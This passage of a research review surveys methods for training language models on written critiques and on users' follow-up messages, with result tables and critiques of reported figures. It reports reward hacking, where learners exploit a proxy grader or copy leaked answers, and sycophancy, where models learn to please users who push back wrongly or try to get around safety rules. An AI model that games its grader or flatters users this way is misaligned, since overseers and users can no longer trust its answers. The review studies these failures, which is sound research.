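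The percentages exclude the failed candidates. In Rescue World, they imply that only 13 of the 24 two-level candidates remained and 9 of these fully followed the wishes. L2HR checks whether an agent completes the task but not whether it does so the way the person asked, so a user would have to watch the other four to notice the problem. The user could then say what was wrong, but L2HR has no step for using the comment.

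## Experiments that train language models on written critiques

In the previous section, a language model interpreted comments for another agent. A language model can also be the learner, reading a comment on its own answer and trying again. But the improvement is lost when the conversation ends unless the model is trained to retain it, so researchers have looked for ways to train models on critiques.

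In most of this work, other language models or checking programs write the critiques, and the aim is a correct answer. The experiments therefore show much more about learning speed and accuracy than about recovering what a person wants.

### One score for a long answer

Most of these studies build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), described earlier, which favours a model's above-average answers to each question. An answer's "advantage" is its score minus the average for that question, and training applies it to every word of the answer. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that a score carries at most one bit of information if it only records whether the final answer is right. A solution can be hundreds of words long, and the model can't learn from that one bit which step went wrong.

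The signal is even weaker when the model rarely succeeds. On one of Song and colleagues' puzzles, the untrained model was right about once in 1,000 attempts. If it wrote answers in groups of eight, more than 99% of the groups would contain no correct answer, and every advantage in those groups would be zero. Song and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a model with success rate ε needs on the order of 1/ε attempts to reliably estimate how to improve.

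Scores also lose information on tasks that have no single right answer. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, give the example of two reviews, one that calls a response redundant but correct and another that calls a response compact but full of typos. A judge might give both responses 0.8, and the model can't learn from that number that the first needs cutting and the second needs proofreading.

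### Learning to answer without the critique

Song and colleagues use critiques in four steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, criticises the answer.
3. The model sees the question, its answer and the critique, and writes a second answer.
4. Training makes a good second answer more likely as a response to the question alone.

The last step matters because users want a good answer the first time. Simply applying GRPO to both attempts made the model better at using critiques, but on most tasks its first attempts were about as good as with ordinary GRPO.

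Song and colleagues call their method self-distillation because the model with a critique acts as a teacher for the same model without one. Suppose the model gets two of eight first attempts right, and after reading the critiques gets all eight second attempts right. Subtracting the average reward of the second attempts would give each of them an advantage of 1 − 1 = 0, so the model would learn nothing from them even though the critiques worked. Song and colleagues instead subtract the average reward of the first attempts, which gives each second attempt an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

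In theory, training should also weight each second answer by its probability without the critique divided by its probability with it. This weight is the product of the same ratio for every word, so if each of 500 words were 2% less likely without the critique, the weight would be about 1/24,000. Weights can differ so much between answers that a few answers dominate the training. Song and colleagues therefore leave the weights out. This biases the update, but it made training more stable and more accurate in their tests.

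The second method, feedback modelling, also trains the model to predict the critique. A failed attempt therefore provides detailed training material even if the second attempt fails too. Learning to predict critiques also prepares the model to criticise its own answers when no outside critic is available.

The learner was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. The table shows the quality of its first attempts after training. The puzzle and maths scores are percentages of correct answers, and the writing scores are out of 10.

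| Task | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO on both attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (trained on DeepMath) | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
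| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

GRPO on both attempts is the fairer baseline because it also uses critiques. On Binary Matrix it reached 95%, so most of the improvement there didn't require either new method. On the other two puzzles, each new method more than doubled this baseline's accuracy. The gains in maths were much smaller, probably because the test questions differed more from the training questions.

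The content of the critiques mattered. Self-distillation worked less well when Song and colleagues replaced each critique with only a statement of whether the answer was correct. In their examples, critiques also helped the model get out of unproductive patterns, such as answering that every problem was impossible.

These results are accuracies at the end of training, so they don't measure learning speed. Unlike ordinary GRPO, the methods also need critiques from a model about 30 times the learner's size and second attempts at questions the learner got wrong. AI judges scored the writing tasks, so the comparison included no human preferences.

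### Learning from a group of failures

Critique-GRPO, the method of Zhang and colleagues described earlier, shows the model one failed answer and its critique, and adds a few of the revised answers to the training group. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes GOLF, which puts all the failed answers to a question in one prompt with their critiques. The model can then combine useful parts of different attempts, such as a good start from one and a later step from another.

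In a preliminary test, Huang and colleagues took 500 maths problems that the model Qwen3-8B had failed four times and let it make four revisions under different conditions.

| What the model saw besides its failed answer | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| Only that the answer was wrong | 0% |
| Other failed attempts | 18.8% |
| A critique by Qwen3-235B | 27.6% |
| Both | 30.4% |

Critiques provided most of the benefit, and the other attempts added a little. During training, GOLF has the model write eight answers to each question and then eight revisions based on the failures. If all the original answers fail and at least one revision succeeds, GOLF replaces one of the failures with a successful revision. It then trains the model to give that revised answer to the original question. GOLF also trains the model to write better revisions, so that it has better answers to add later.

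A version that added the best revision to every group, rather than only when the model was stuck, did much worse on every benchmark.

For conversational tasks, Huang and colleagues used 7,500 requests from real chatbot users. Qwen3-235B judged whether each answer was better than a reference answer by GPT-4o and wrote the critique. The critic therefore had access to a strong answer to the same request, although its prompt prohibited copying. Because models judged the results, the target was an AI judge's preference.

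With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the starting model, GOLF averaged 50.2 across the conversational benchmarks, compared with 40.9 for Critique-GRPO, the best alternative. However, one of GOLF's scores is doubtful, because the results table lists 69.7 on AlpacaEval while the text describes a 12.7% improvement over a baseline of 43.2, which would be 48.7. Without this score, GOLF's lead falls from 9.3 points to 5.9. With Qwen3-8B, GOLF beat the best alternative by only 2.2 points.

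On Llama, Critique-GRPO scored only 1 point higher on average than GRPO with the same judge, and on Qwen the two did equally well. These comparisons come from the developers of a competing method, but they suggest adding critiques doesn't guarantee a large gain.

### What "2.2 times" counts

Huang and colleagues report that GOLF is about 2.2 times as sample-efficient as GRPO with the same judge, based on how many training steps GOLF needed to match GRPO's final performance. On AlpacaEval, GOLF needed 80 steps, a 2.25-fold improvement, which implies that GRPO took 180.

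But GOLF writes 16 answers per request at each step, counting revisions, while GRPO writes eight. For each place in a training batch, GOLF used 80 steps × 16 = 1,280 answers and GRPO used 180 steps × 8 = 1,440, only about 1.1 times as many. This advantage could easily disappear after counting the computation needed to read longer prompts and judge the revisions.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge the doubling. They ran GRPO with 16 answers per request, and GOLF still scored higher on all five benchmarks, though by only 0.6 points on one. This is good evidence that critiques can give better final results than generating more answers, but it doesn't show that GOLF reaches a given result with half the computation.

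In the other experiments, programs provided the feedback and the target was a correct result. For instructions such as "use at least 100 different words", a program turned the result of an automatic check into a sentence. For programming tasks, the feedback was error messages and failed tests. GOLF solved 47.7% of the programming tasks, compared with 44.1% for GRPO, and was 1.5 times as sample-efficient. If GOLF also wrote twice as many answers per step on these tasks, it needed more answers in total than GRPO did to reach GRPO's level.

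For maths, the "critique" was a standard message that said the answer was wrong and gave the right one. Qwen3-8B scored 58.5% on the AIME 2024 competition problems with GOLF, 55.5% with Critique-GRPO and 55.1% with GRPO.

### Leaked answers and ignored examples

In *LANPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) added the correct answer to the model's prompt for each training problem. Accuracy on the training problems rose sharply, but accuracy on test problems was no better than with GRPO. The model had learned to use the answer in its prompt instead of getting better at maths.

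GOLF also reveals the right answer in maths, yet its test results improved. One likely reason is that it trains the model to produce the revised solution from the question alone, so the prompt contains no answer to copy. In Li and colleagues' method, the model trains with the extra material still in its prompt, so it can earn rewards by copying.

To avoid leakage, they have the model review its own earlier attempt without knowing whether it was right. The model checks the reasoning step by step and writes a new solution. An automatic checker scores the new solution, so the reward still depends on the right answer, but the model never sees that answer.

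The researchers also tried showing the model correct solutions to other problems. These examples improved its accuracy at test time, but during training the model often ignored them and answered directly. Li and colleagues call this behaviour collapse. The model gets the same reward for a correct answer whether or not it uses the examples, and ignoring them is usually simpler. It sometimes ignored a useful method because the example problem looked different from the one it was solving.

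To prevent this, Li and colleagues changed what the model sees in three ways:

- They select examples only from very similar problems (at least 0.9 on a similarity score).
- The model condenses past solutions into general principles and common mistakes.
- The prompt tells the model to analyse this advice before it plans its own solution.

The model first practised these skills on 3,000 examples written by another model, DeepSeek-V3, then wrote its own reviews and summaries. The table shows average accuracy on four maths tests without any advice or second attempt. The GRPO models had the same preparation.

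| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.8% | 62.3% |
| Reviewing its own attempts | 44.3% | 64.0% |
| Advice from other problems | 44.7% | 64.9% |
| Both | 44.1% | 62.9% |

Each kind of feedback improved accuracy by about 1.5 to 2.6 points, and combining them helped less than using either alone. The paper's introduction reports a gain of up to 9.27 points on the AIME 2025 problems, but the largest gain in its results table is 7.9. Even the 7.9-point gain comes from comparing a model that could correct its answer during the test with a GRPO model that could not. Without self-correction, the largest gain is 3.9 points.

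The similarity requirement is also less clearly helpful than the researchers suggest. On its own, the smaller model averaged 45.6% without the requirement and 44.7% with it. The requirement helped only when the model could look up past advice during the test (47.4% with it, 46.4% without).

Li and colleagues compare the methods after the same number of training steps. They acknowledge that using longer prompts and writing summaries requires extra computing, but they don't measure how much. As with GOLF, a method that takes no more training steps than another may still use more computing.

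### Scoring the passages a critique mentions

Another method, *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), keeps the numerical reward but makes it more precise. It matches each phrase of a critique to the part of the answer it refers to, and uses the matches to update the model for those parts. For example, if a critic writes "good opening, but the date is wrong", training can encourage the opening and discourage the date without penalising the whole answer.

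The method accepts critiques from people or programs. Wang and colleagues report that it did better at summarising, programming and answering questions than reinforcement learning with a single score. These tasks mix correctness with matters of taste, so the results are relevant to both.

Song and colleagues object that this approach still reduces language to numbers. A negative score for the date indicates an error there but doesn't give the correct date. If the critic supplied the date, a model that rewrites its answer could use it immediately, while a model that receives only scores would have to find it by trial and error.

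### Asking for an answer that would get good feedback

Luo and colleagues train a language model on comments directly, without turning them into rewards. They put each comment before the question and train the model to produce the answer that received the comment. The model learns from bad answers as well as good ones, because it learns which answers go with which comments. When asking a new question, a user can first write the comment they would like to give the answer.

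The method is another use of Bayes' rule:

π(o | x, c) ∝ π_ref(o | x) · P(c | x, o)

Here x is the question, o is an answer, c is a comment and π_ref is the original model. P(c | x, o) is the probability that a reviewer would make this comment about this answer. This model infers which answer would have led to a comment, whereas the pragmatic listener in the mushroom task infers a reward function from an utterance.

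Suppose the original model answers a question well 10% of the time. A reviewer says "correct and clear" about 80% of the good answers and 5% of the bad ones. Good answers then make up 0.08/(0.08 + 0.045), or 64%, of the answers that receive this comment. A model that has learned the relationship between comments and answers perfectly would therefore answer well 64% of the time when asked for a "correct and clear" answer.

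After this first stage, the model repeatedly answers questions that have a positive comment in front of them, receives new comments on its answers, and trains on the answers paired with those comments. If it was asked for a clear answer but wrote a confusing one, it learns to associate that answer with the criticism it received.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on maths and general reasoning with Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-5-nano wrote all the comments, and the target was correct answers.

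| Method | Maths | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Training only on correct answers | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Training only on correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Comments, first stage | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| Comments, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

After both stages, the method did about as well as the best score-based alternative. It did not learn noticeably faster, since both it and GRPO reached their highest maths accuracy within about 30 steps of the second stage. The GRPO models learned from GPT-5-nano's scores to make the comparison equal, but a program could have checked the maths answers directly, which might have provided a stronger baseline.

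Comments replaced the reward in training, but the experiment still depended on knowing which answers were correct. In the first stage, the researchers discarded questions that the model always or never got right, and picked one correct and one incorrect answer to each remaining question. They also used GPT-5-nano's scores to choose the positive comments. Their description of the method as working without answer checking, scores or data filtering is therefore only partly true of the experiment.

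The model's response to different comments is more relevant to people's preferences. On one maths test, it answered correctly 68.5% of the time when given a positive comment and 17.1% of the time when given a very negative one. When the comment mentioned unnecessary code, 74.3% of its answers contained code. The model had therefore learned to connect comments with both accuracy and style. A method like this could serve users with different tastes without learning a separate reward function for each, but they would need to know which comment to ask for.

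Luo and colleagues also had GPT-5-nano imitate casual user comments, such as "I'm satisfied with the final result." Training on these gave 32.8% accuracy in maths, compared with 35.3% for professional-style reviews under the same settings. This suggests that comments needn't be detailed to be useful, but real users' comments may be less closely related to an answer's quality than the imitations were.

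*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) had already used comments in this way for tasks closer to preferences, namely making text less toxic, summarising and writing dialogue. In some cases the feedback came from a language model. The paper reports that on summarising, a task without a single right answer, the method matched PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with 20% of the samples. Using fewer samples doesn't by itself show how much computing the method saved.

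Human-written critiques are rarer. *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language* (2023) trained the 40-billion-parameter Falcon model on about 1,000 of them. Collecting that many from people is feasible, but several of the methods above require a new critique every time the model fails.

### When feedback spreads too far

A person who comments on one answer may not say how widely the comment applies. Someone who asks for a funeral speech and comments, "Leave out the jokes," probably doesn't want the model to leave jokes out of birthday cards. While the comment is in the conversation, the model can see that it refers to a funeral speech, but if training teaches the model to write without jokes, the change may affect every request.

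This is over-generalised feedback, similar to the mushroom listener overestimating the horizon and applying advice about one patch to all the others. To detect it, a researcher would have to test the model on birthday cards as well as funeral speeches, because the comment applies to every funeral speech. One way to prevent it is to include requests the comment doesn't apply to in training, paired with the model's original answers, so that the model learns when not to change its answer.

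Luo and colleagues had a related problem with comments about length. When they asked for concise answers during training, the model wrote shorter ones, the reviewer praised them for being concise, and training made the next answers shorter still. Answers kept shrinking even though maths problems often require long reasoning, and training became unstable.

To fix this, they removed comments about length from the positive comments they used to request answers. This was reasonable for a maths experiment, but it wouldn't help a user who wants shorter answers. A system for personal preferences would have to learn both that the user likes short answers and when an answer is short enough.

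### Training a stand-in for the expert

On many tasks, only an expert can judge whether an answer is good, and no expert has time to judge every attempt during training. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) train a proxy reward model to score the learner's answers in the expert's place, based on a limited number of written critiques.

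A learner can exploit a proxy's mistakes. Suppose an expert judging stories values good plots, while the proxy rewards both good plots and elaborate language. At first, training improves both. Once the plots are hard to improve further, the learner can still raise the proxy's score by adding adjectives. The expert's score then starts to fall while the proxy's keeps rising, which is called over-optimisation.

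Ye and Benton therefore repeat three steps:

1. The learner trains on the proxy's scores until the expert's scores begin to fall.
2. The expert writes critiques of the learner's latest answers.
3. The researchers update the proxy with these critiques, and training continues.

New critiques are useful because the learner's answers have changed. The early stories used to train a proxy may include no examples of the elaborate style that the learner has since adopted. Stopping early also matters, because the researchers found over-optimisation hard to reverse.

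In the experiments, a stronger language model served as the expert. Claude Opus 4.1 judged 1,000-word stories written by Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged plans that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for AI safety experiments. The target was the stronger model's judgement, expressed as a score out of 100. Researchers could therefore measure how well training recovered the target, much as they can when they assign a reward function to human speakers.

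Ye and Benton first trained the learners directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 gradings. The scores rose by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then calculated what share of this gain each proxy achieved:

share recovered = (score with proxy − original score) / (score with expert − original score)

A proxy that raised the story score by 19.5 points would therefore have recovered 50%. The learner and the proxy started from the same small model.

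| Proxy | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Small model with the expert's grading prompt | 8% | 39% |
| Small model with a rubric based on critiques | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert gradings | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Small model trained on the critiques | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

The rubrics clearly helped with stories but were no better than the simple grading prompt for plans. Later updates to the rubrics added little in either task. Training the proxy on critiques worked much better, probably because a short rubric can't capture everything in thousands of detailed reviews.

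The researchers also tested whether the words in the reviews mattered. A proxy trained only on the expert's scores became over-optimised within 200 steps of each update, even when it had as many gradings as the most data-intensive version of the full method. In another test, a proxy trained on written feedback without scores did as well as one trained on both. This is unusually direct evidence that written critiques help a model learn an evaluator's standards.

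To understand when a proxy fails, Ye and Benton measured whether it agreed with the expert about which answers to the same prompt were above average. Under simplifying assumptions, the change in the expert's score is proportional to

average of (expert's score × proxy's advantage)

If the proxy and the expert agree more than they disagree, training on the proxy should raise the expert's score. Agreement generally fell during training and recovered after an update. But it wasn't a reliable warning, because the expert's score sometimes fell while agreement was still positive. Measuring agreement accurately also takes about 1,000 expert gradings, which offsets some of the savings from using the proxy.

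The savings are measured in expert gradings, including those used for monitoring, and leave out computing. With rubrics, for example, the small model graded each story six times and the results were averaged, while the other methods required extra training for the proxy. Counting this way makes sense if the expert's time is the main cost, but it doesn't mean that the whole process is 20 or 50 times cheaper.

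The number of critiques can still be large. The rubric method used about 3,000 expert gradings, which Ye and Benton describe as roughly 50 times fewer than direct training. That puts direct training at about 150,000, and 20 times fewer than that would be about 7,500. At ten minutes each, 7,500 detailed reviews would take human experts 1,250 hours.

Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. They also note that a language model is a simplified substitute for a human expert. Opus used the same grading prompt throughout, and its repeated grades for the same story typically differed by 4 to 5 points. Human experts may change their standards during a project or disagree with each other, which would give a proxy trained on their critiques a less consistent target to learn.

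Even the expert's own score, which the researchers used as the true target, became a poor guide when the learners trained on it directly for too long. The learners' answers became repetitive, and the score didn't penalise this enough, so the researchers had to judge when the answers were too alike and end training by hand.

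## Evidence from people's conversations with deployed assistants

In the experiments so far, researchers either chose the target or recruited people to give feedback. People who use a chat assistant for their own purposes also comment on its answers without being asked. They say a fact is wrong, ask for a shorter version, or repeat their question. Such comments would be a cheap source of training data, but only the users know what they wanted.

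### How often users comment

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for explicit feedback in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 language models. One of the researchers read 300 conversations and kept the 223 that were in English and inoffensive. Of these, 77 (35%) contained a total of 101 feedback comments.

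| What the user does | Example | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asks for something the answer lacked | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and how to fix it | "No, I wanted you to..." | 18 |
| Only points out an error | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praises the answer | "Thank you!" | 9 |

Praise is probably rare because a correction can get the user a better answer, while thanks can't.

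Other estimates are higher. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o classify the messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 45% of the messages after a user's first one repeated the request, gave feedback or praised the answer. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 34 random WildChat conversations themselves and found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of them.

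Part of the difference comes from disagreement over what counts as feedback. In one chat, a user asked how the model worked, got a general description, and then asked whether they could make one on their own computer. The program that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used to find feedback treated the second question as a sign that the first answer was incomplete, while the human annotator considered it a new question.

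That program, a prompted language model called Mixtral, flagged 134 comments as feedback in the hand-checked conversations. Of these, 58 were correct, and it missed 43 of the 101 real ones. With a better prompt and GPT-4o-mini, Liu and colleagues found only 36% of the feedback in their fully annotated conversations, and 61% of what the model flagged was correct. Newer models would probably do better, but people don't fully agree on what counts as feedback.

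### Training on praise

Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran their program on the whole collection and trained Mistral-7B on about 8,400 answers that users seemed to praise. A human annotator preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in 77% of comparisons.

Most of this improvement didn't depend on the praise. The original model had no chat training, so almost any reasonable conversations would have helped it. When the researchers trained it on random chats instead, GPT-4 rated the result better than the original model 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the praised answers. With two other automatic judges, the gaps were 4 and 6 points. Adding answers that users had criticised, as examples to avoid, raised the 78% to 79%.

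### Using what the complaint says

Users who complain about an answer may also say what a better one would look like. To test whether this helps, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests whose first answer had drawn a complaint, showing it either the request alone or the request with the old answer and the complaint. They then trained two small models on 20,000 new answers of each kind and tested them on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by researchers, and WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests from real users.

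| Conversations and model | MT-Bench, complaint hidden | MT-Bench, complaint used | WildBench, complaint hidden | WildBench, complaint used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna-7B | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral-7B | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna-7B | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral-7B | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped in three of the four comparisons on MT-Bench and hurt in all four on WildBench, where Vicuna fell below its original score of 26.0. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests state clearly what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes follows such requests less closely. The model may also over-generalise a comment, for instance by making every pasta recipe vegan because one user wanted a vegan one.

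In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) replied that the comments are useful and that automatic judges overlook the improvement they bring. They had a model discard comments that reflected only one user's wishes, which left 48%. Two models then revised the criticised answers, with and without seeing the comment. In 1,000 real cases, Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem 89% of the time with the comment and 70% without it. The smaller Qwen3-8B fixed it 53% of the time with the comment and 26% without it.

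A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged each pair of revisions without seeing the comment. When only the revision that used the comment had fixed the problem, the judge preferred it 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen. A model could therefore get better at doing what users ask and still lose points on a benchmark with an AI judge.

This is a plausible explanation for some of the disappointing results, but the evidence from real conversations is weak. Another AI judge decided whether each problem was fixed, and it agreed with a human annotator only slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The study also trained no models, so it doesn't show that the losses on WildBench were a measurement error.

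### Preferring the rewritten answer

Jin and colleagues got better results from follow-ups in WildChat. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct revise each unsatisfactory answer using the user's next message, and trained the model to prefer the revision to the original. During training, the model also saw a summary of the user's preferences based on their other conversations.

The model was tested on later conversations from 100 users. An AI judge (OpenAI's o3) used each user's history to decide whether that user would prefer the model's answer or ChatGPT's original one. The model won 32.5% of the time before training and 52.0% after. A model trained on answers rewritten from scratch, without the follow-ups, won 46.3%, so the follow-ups contributed 5.7 points of the 19.5-point gain. On AlpacaEval, a standard test of answers to single requests, they added only half a point.

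The gain also depended on filtering. The researchers removed low-quality examples and any revision that a reward model scored below the original. On the test with users' histories, they report a gain of 23.4 points with filtering and 2.5 without it. Some of what they removed was harmful or contradictory feedback. But the filter can also remove a revision because the user wanted something that the reward model scores low. The reward model's input included the summary of the user's preferences, which should make this less common, but the summary won't contain a preference the user is expressing for the first time.

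### Learning from the next message directly

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a rewritten answer. Their method calculates how likely the model was to write each word of its answer, first from the conversation up to that point and then with the user's next message added to the prompt. The difference determines how training changes the word's probability:

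advantage of a word = ln [ P(word | conversation, next message) / P(word | conversation) ]

In one example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The assistant answers yes in a full sentence, and the user complains that they wanted only YES or NO. Suppose the complaint lowers the probability of the word "water" from 40% to 10%. The word's advantage is then ln(0.10/0.40), or about −1.39, and training makes the model less likely to continue past "YES". If the user had changed the subject instead, the probability would barely change and the model would learn little.

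The researchers trained on about 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected because they contained feedback. Qwen3-8B improved on all five of the main benchmarks, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on difficult maths and coding questions. When trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, Qwen3-8B gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and lost 0.6 on maths and coding. The method therefore works fairly well with messy data, but these results only compare each model with itself before this training, so they don't show how much of the gain came from what users wrote.

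This method uses the whole next message, which may mix a correction with a personal wish and a new request. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) have the model split each message into parts. The model learns to make necessary corrections by default. A separately trained component determines when an optional refinement, such as adding an analogy, suits a new request. The model learns nothing from the remaining parts.

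Qwen3-8B classified the parts of 15,000 real interactions as corrections (19%), optional refinements (43%) or unusable (38%). Training a 14-billion-parameter model with the full method raised its instruction-following score by 3.8 points, but its win rate on new requests from the same source rose by only about 1 point. When the researchers also trained optional refinements into the default behaviour, the instruction-following score was 2.1 points lower than with the full method. This supports the concern that one user's wishes can wrongly affect how the model responds to others.

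### Judging success without a known target

*UPSHIFT* (2026), which also learns from users' follow-ups, states the assumption behind this approach as a formula:

average of [ R(answer after the comment) − R(answer before it) ] > 0

R is how much this user values an answer to the original request, and the average is taken over messages that contain feedback. The assumption allows for exceptions, since the model may misunderstand a comment, the user may have moved on to the next step, or their goal may have changed. But researchers can't check even the average directly, because the conversation doesn't record R.

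Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that their method maximises the user's hidden reward under idealised assumptions about how users reply and how the model uses the replies. The proof explains why the method could work, but it can't show that real users satisfy the assumptions.

Researchers therefore rely on substitutes for the user. Jin and colleagues recruited ten people, who 72.6% of the time preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's. This is better evidence than an AI judge's opinion, but the ten were judging turns from other people's conversations, taken from WildChat. *WildReward* (2026) reports that reward models trained on real user interactions match or beat conventional ones on standard tests. Those tests measure agreement with their own labels, so a reward model can score well without having learned what the users in its training data wanted.

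Simulated users solve this problem because researchers can choose their preferences. In one test, Kleine Buening and colleagues' model learned to write concise, casual summaries for beginners, and after 200 interactions it beat its original version more than 95% of the time. However, one language model both played the user and judged the summaries. Simulated users also give clearer feedback than real users. Li and colleagues found fully usable feedback in 97.0% of tasks with simulated users and 50.4% with real ones.

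### Who comments, and why

Even if a model interpreted every comment correctly, it could still misjudge what users want. Suppose an assistant writes long answers, which 700 of 1,000 users like and 300 dislike. If 1% of the satisfied users say thanks and 30% of the dissatisfied ones complain, the log will contain 7 thanks and 90 complaints. A model trained on these comments would learn to write shorter answers, even though most users like the long ones.

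The type of request also affects how people respond to an answer they like. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of copying text, which some systems treat as a sign of approval. People often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy from a casual chat, even one they enjoyed.

A complaint may also reflect the quality of the request more than that of the answer. Liu and colleagues scored the requests that led to complaints on qualities such as specificity. These requests scored slightly worse than random ones in the LMSYS data, but not in WildChat. Refusals don't explain many complaints, since they made up less than 3% of answers in both datasets.

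### Learning to please the commenter

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) uses "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to seek human approval in unwanted ways. Training on user comments could encourage sycophancy. If a user tells the assistant that a correct answer is wrong, the message can look like a valid correction, and training on it may make the model more willing to abandon correct answers.

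Praise can be just as misleading. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average in both collections. Some users had praised the model for answering requests it should have refused, and many of the praised LMSYS requests the researchers read were attempts to get around its safety rules. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could deliberately steer a model that keeps learning from them, and that their method can't by itself distinguish harmful feedback from useful feedback. Their benchmarks test whether the model follows instructions and answers well, so they wouldn't detect such steering.

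Sycophancy is also hard to measure. A common test counts how often a model changes its answer when a user disagrees. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that this count mixes how strongly the user's claim affects the model with how certain the model was of its original answer. A model that changes its answer more often after training may only have become less certain.

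Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, measured a related failure with simulated users. A small language model worked on shopping tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts that a second model judged successful. The second model based this judgment on the user's reaction, without seeing the result. When users gave up but remained polite, one version of the second model mistook their remarks for approval. In three of five runs, the shopping model's performance collapsed after the first night of training on such mistakes. Across 97 two-week runs, models that trained on a larger share of failed attempts generally performed worse by the end (rank correlation of −0.81).

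A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs performed about as well as models trained on the true outcomes. By day 60, they had declined to the level of models that judged their own work, even though few failures had entered the training data. Kongsilp attributes the decline to a shortage of training examples.

In a separate customer-service test, customers couldn't see whether the assistant had completed their request. The second model interpreted their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it selected for training, the assistant had failed and the customer had thanked it. Interpreting their words better wouldn't have helped, because the customers didn't know the assistant had failed.
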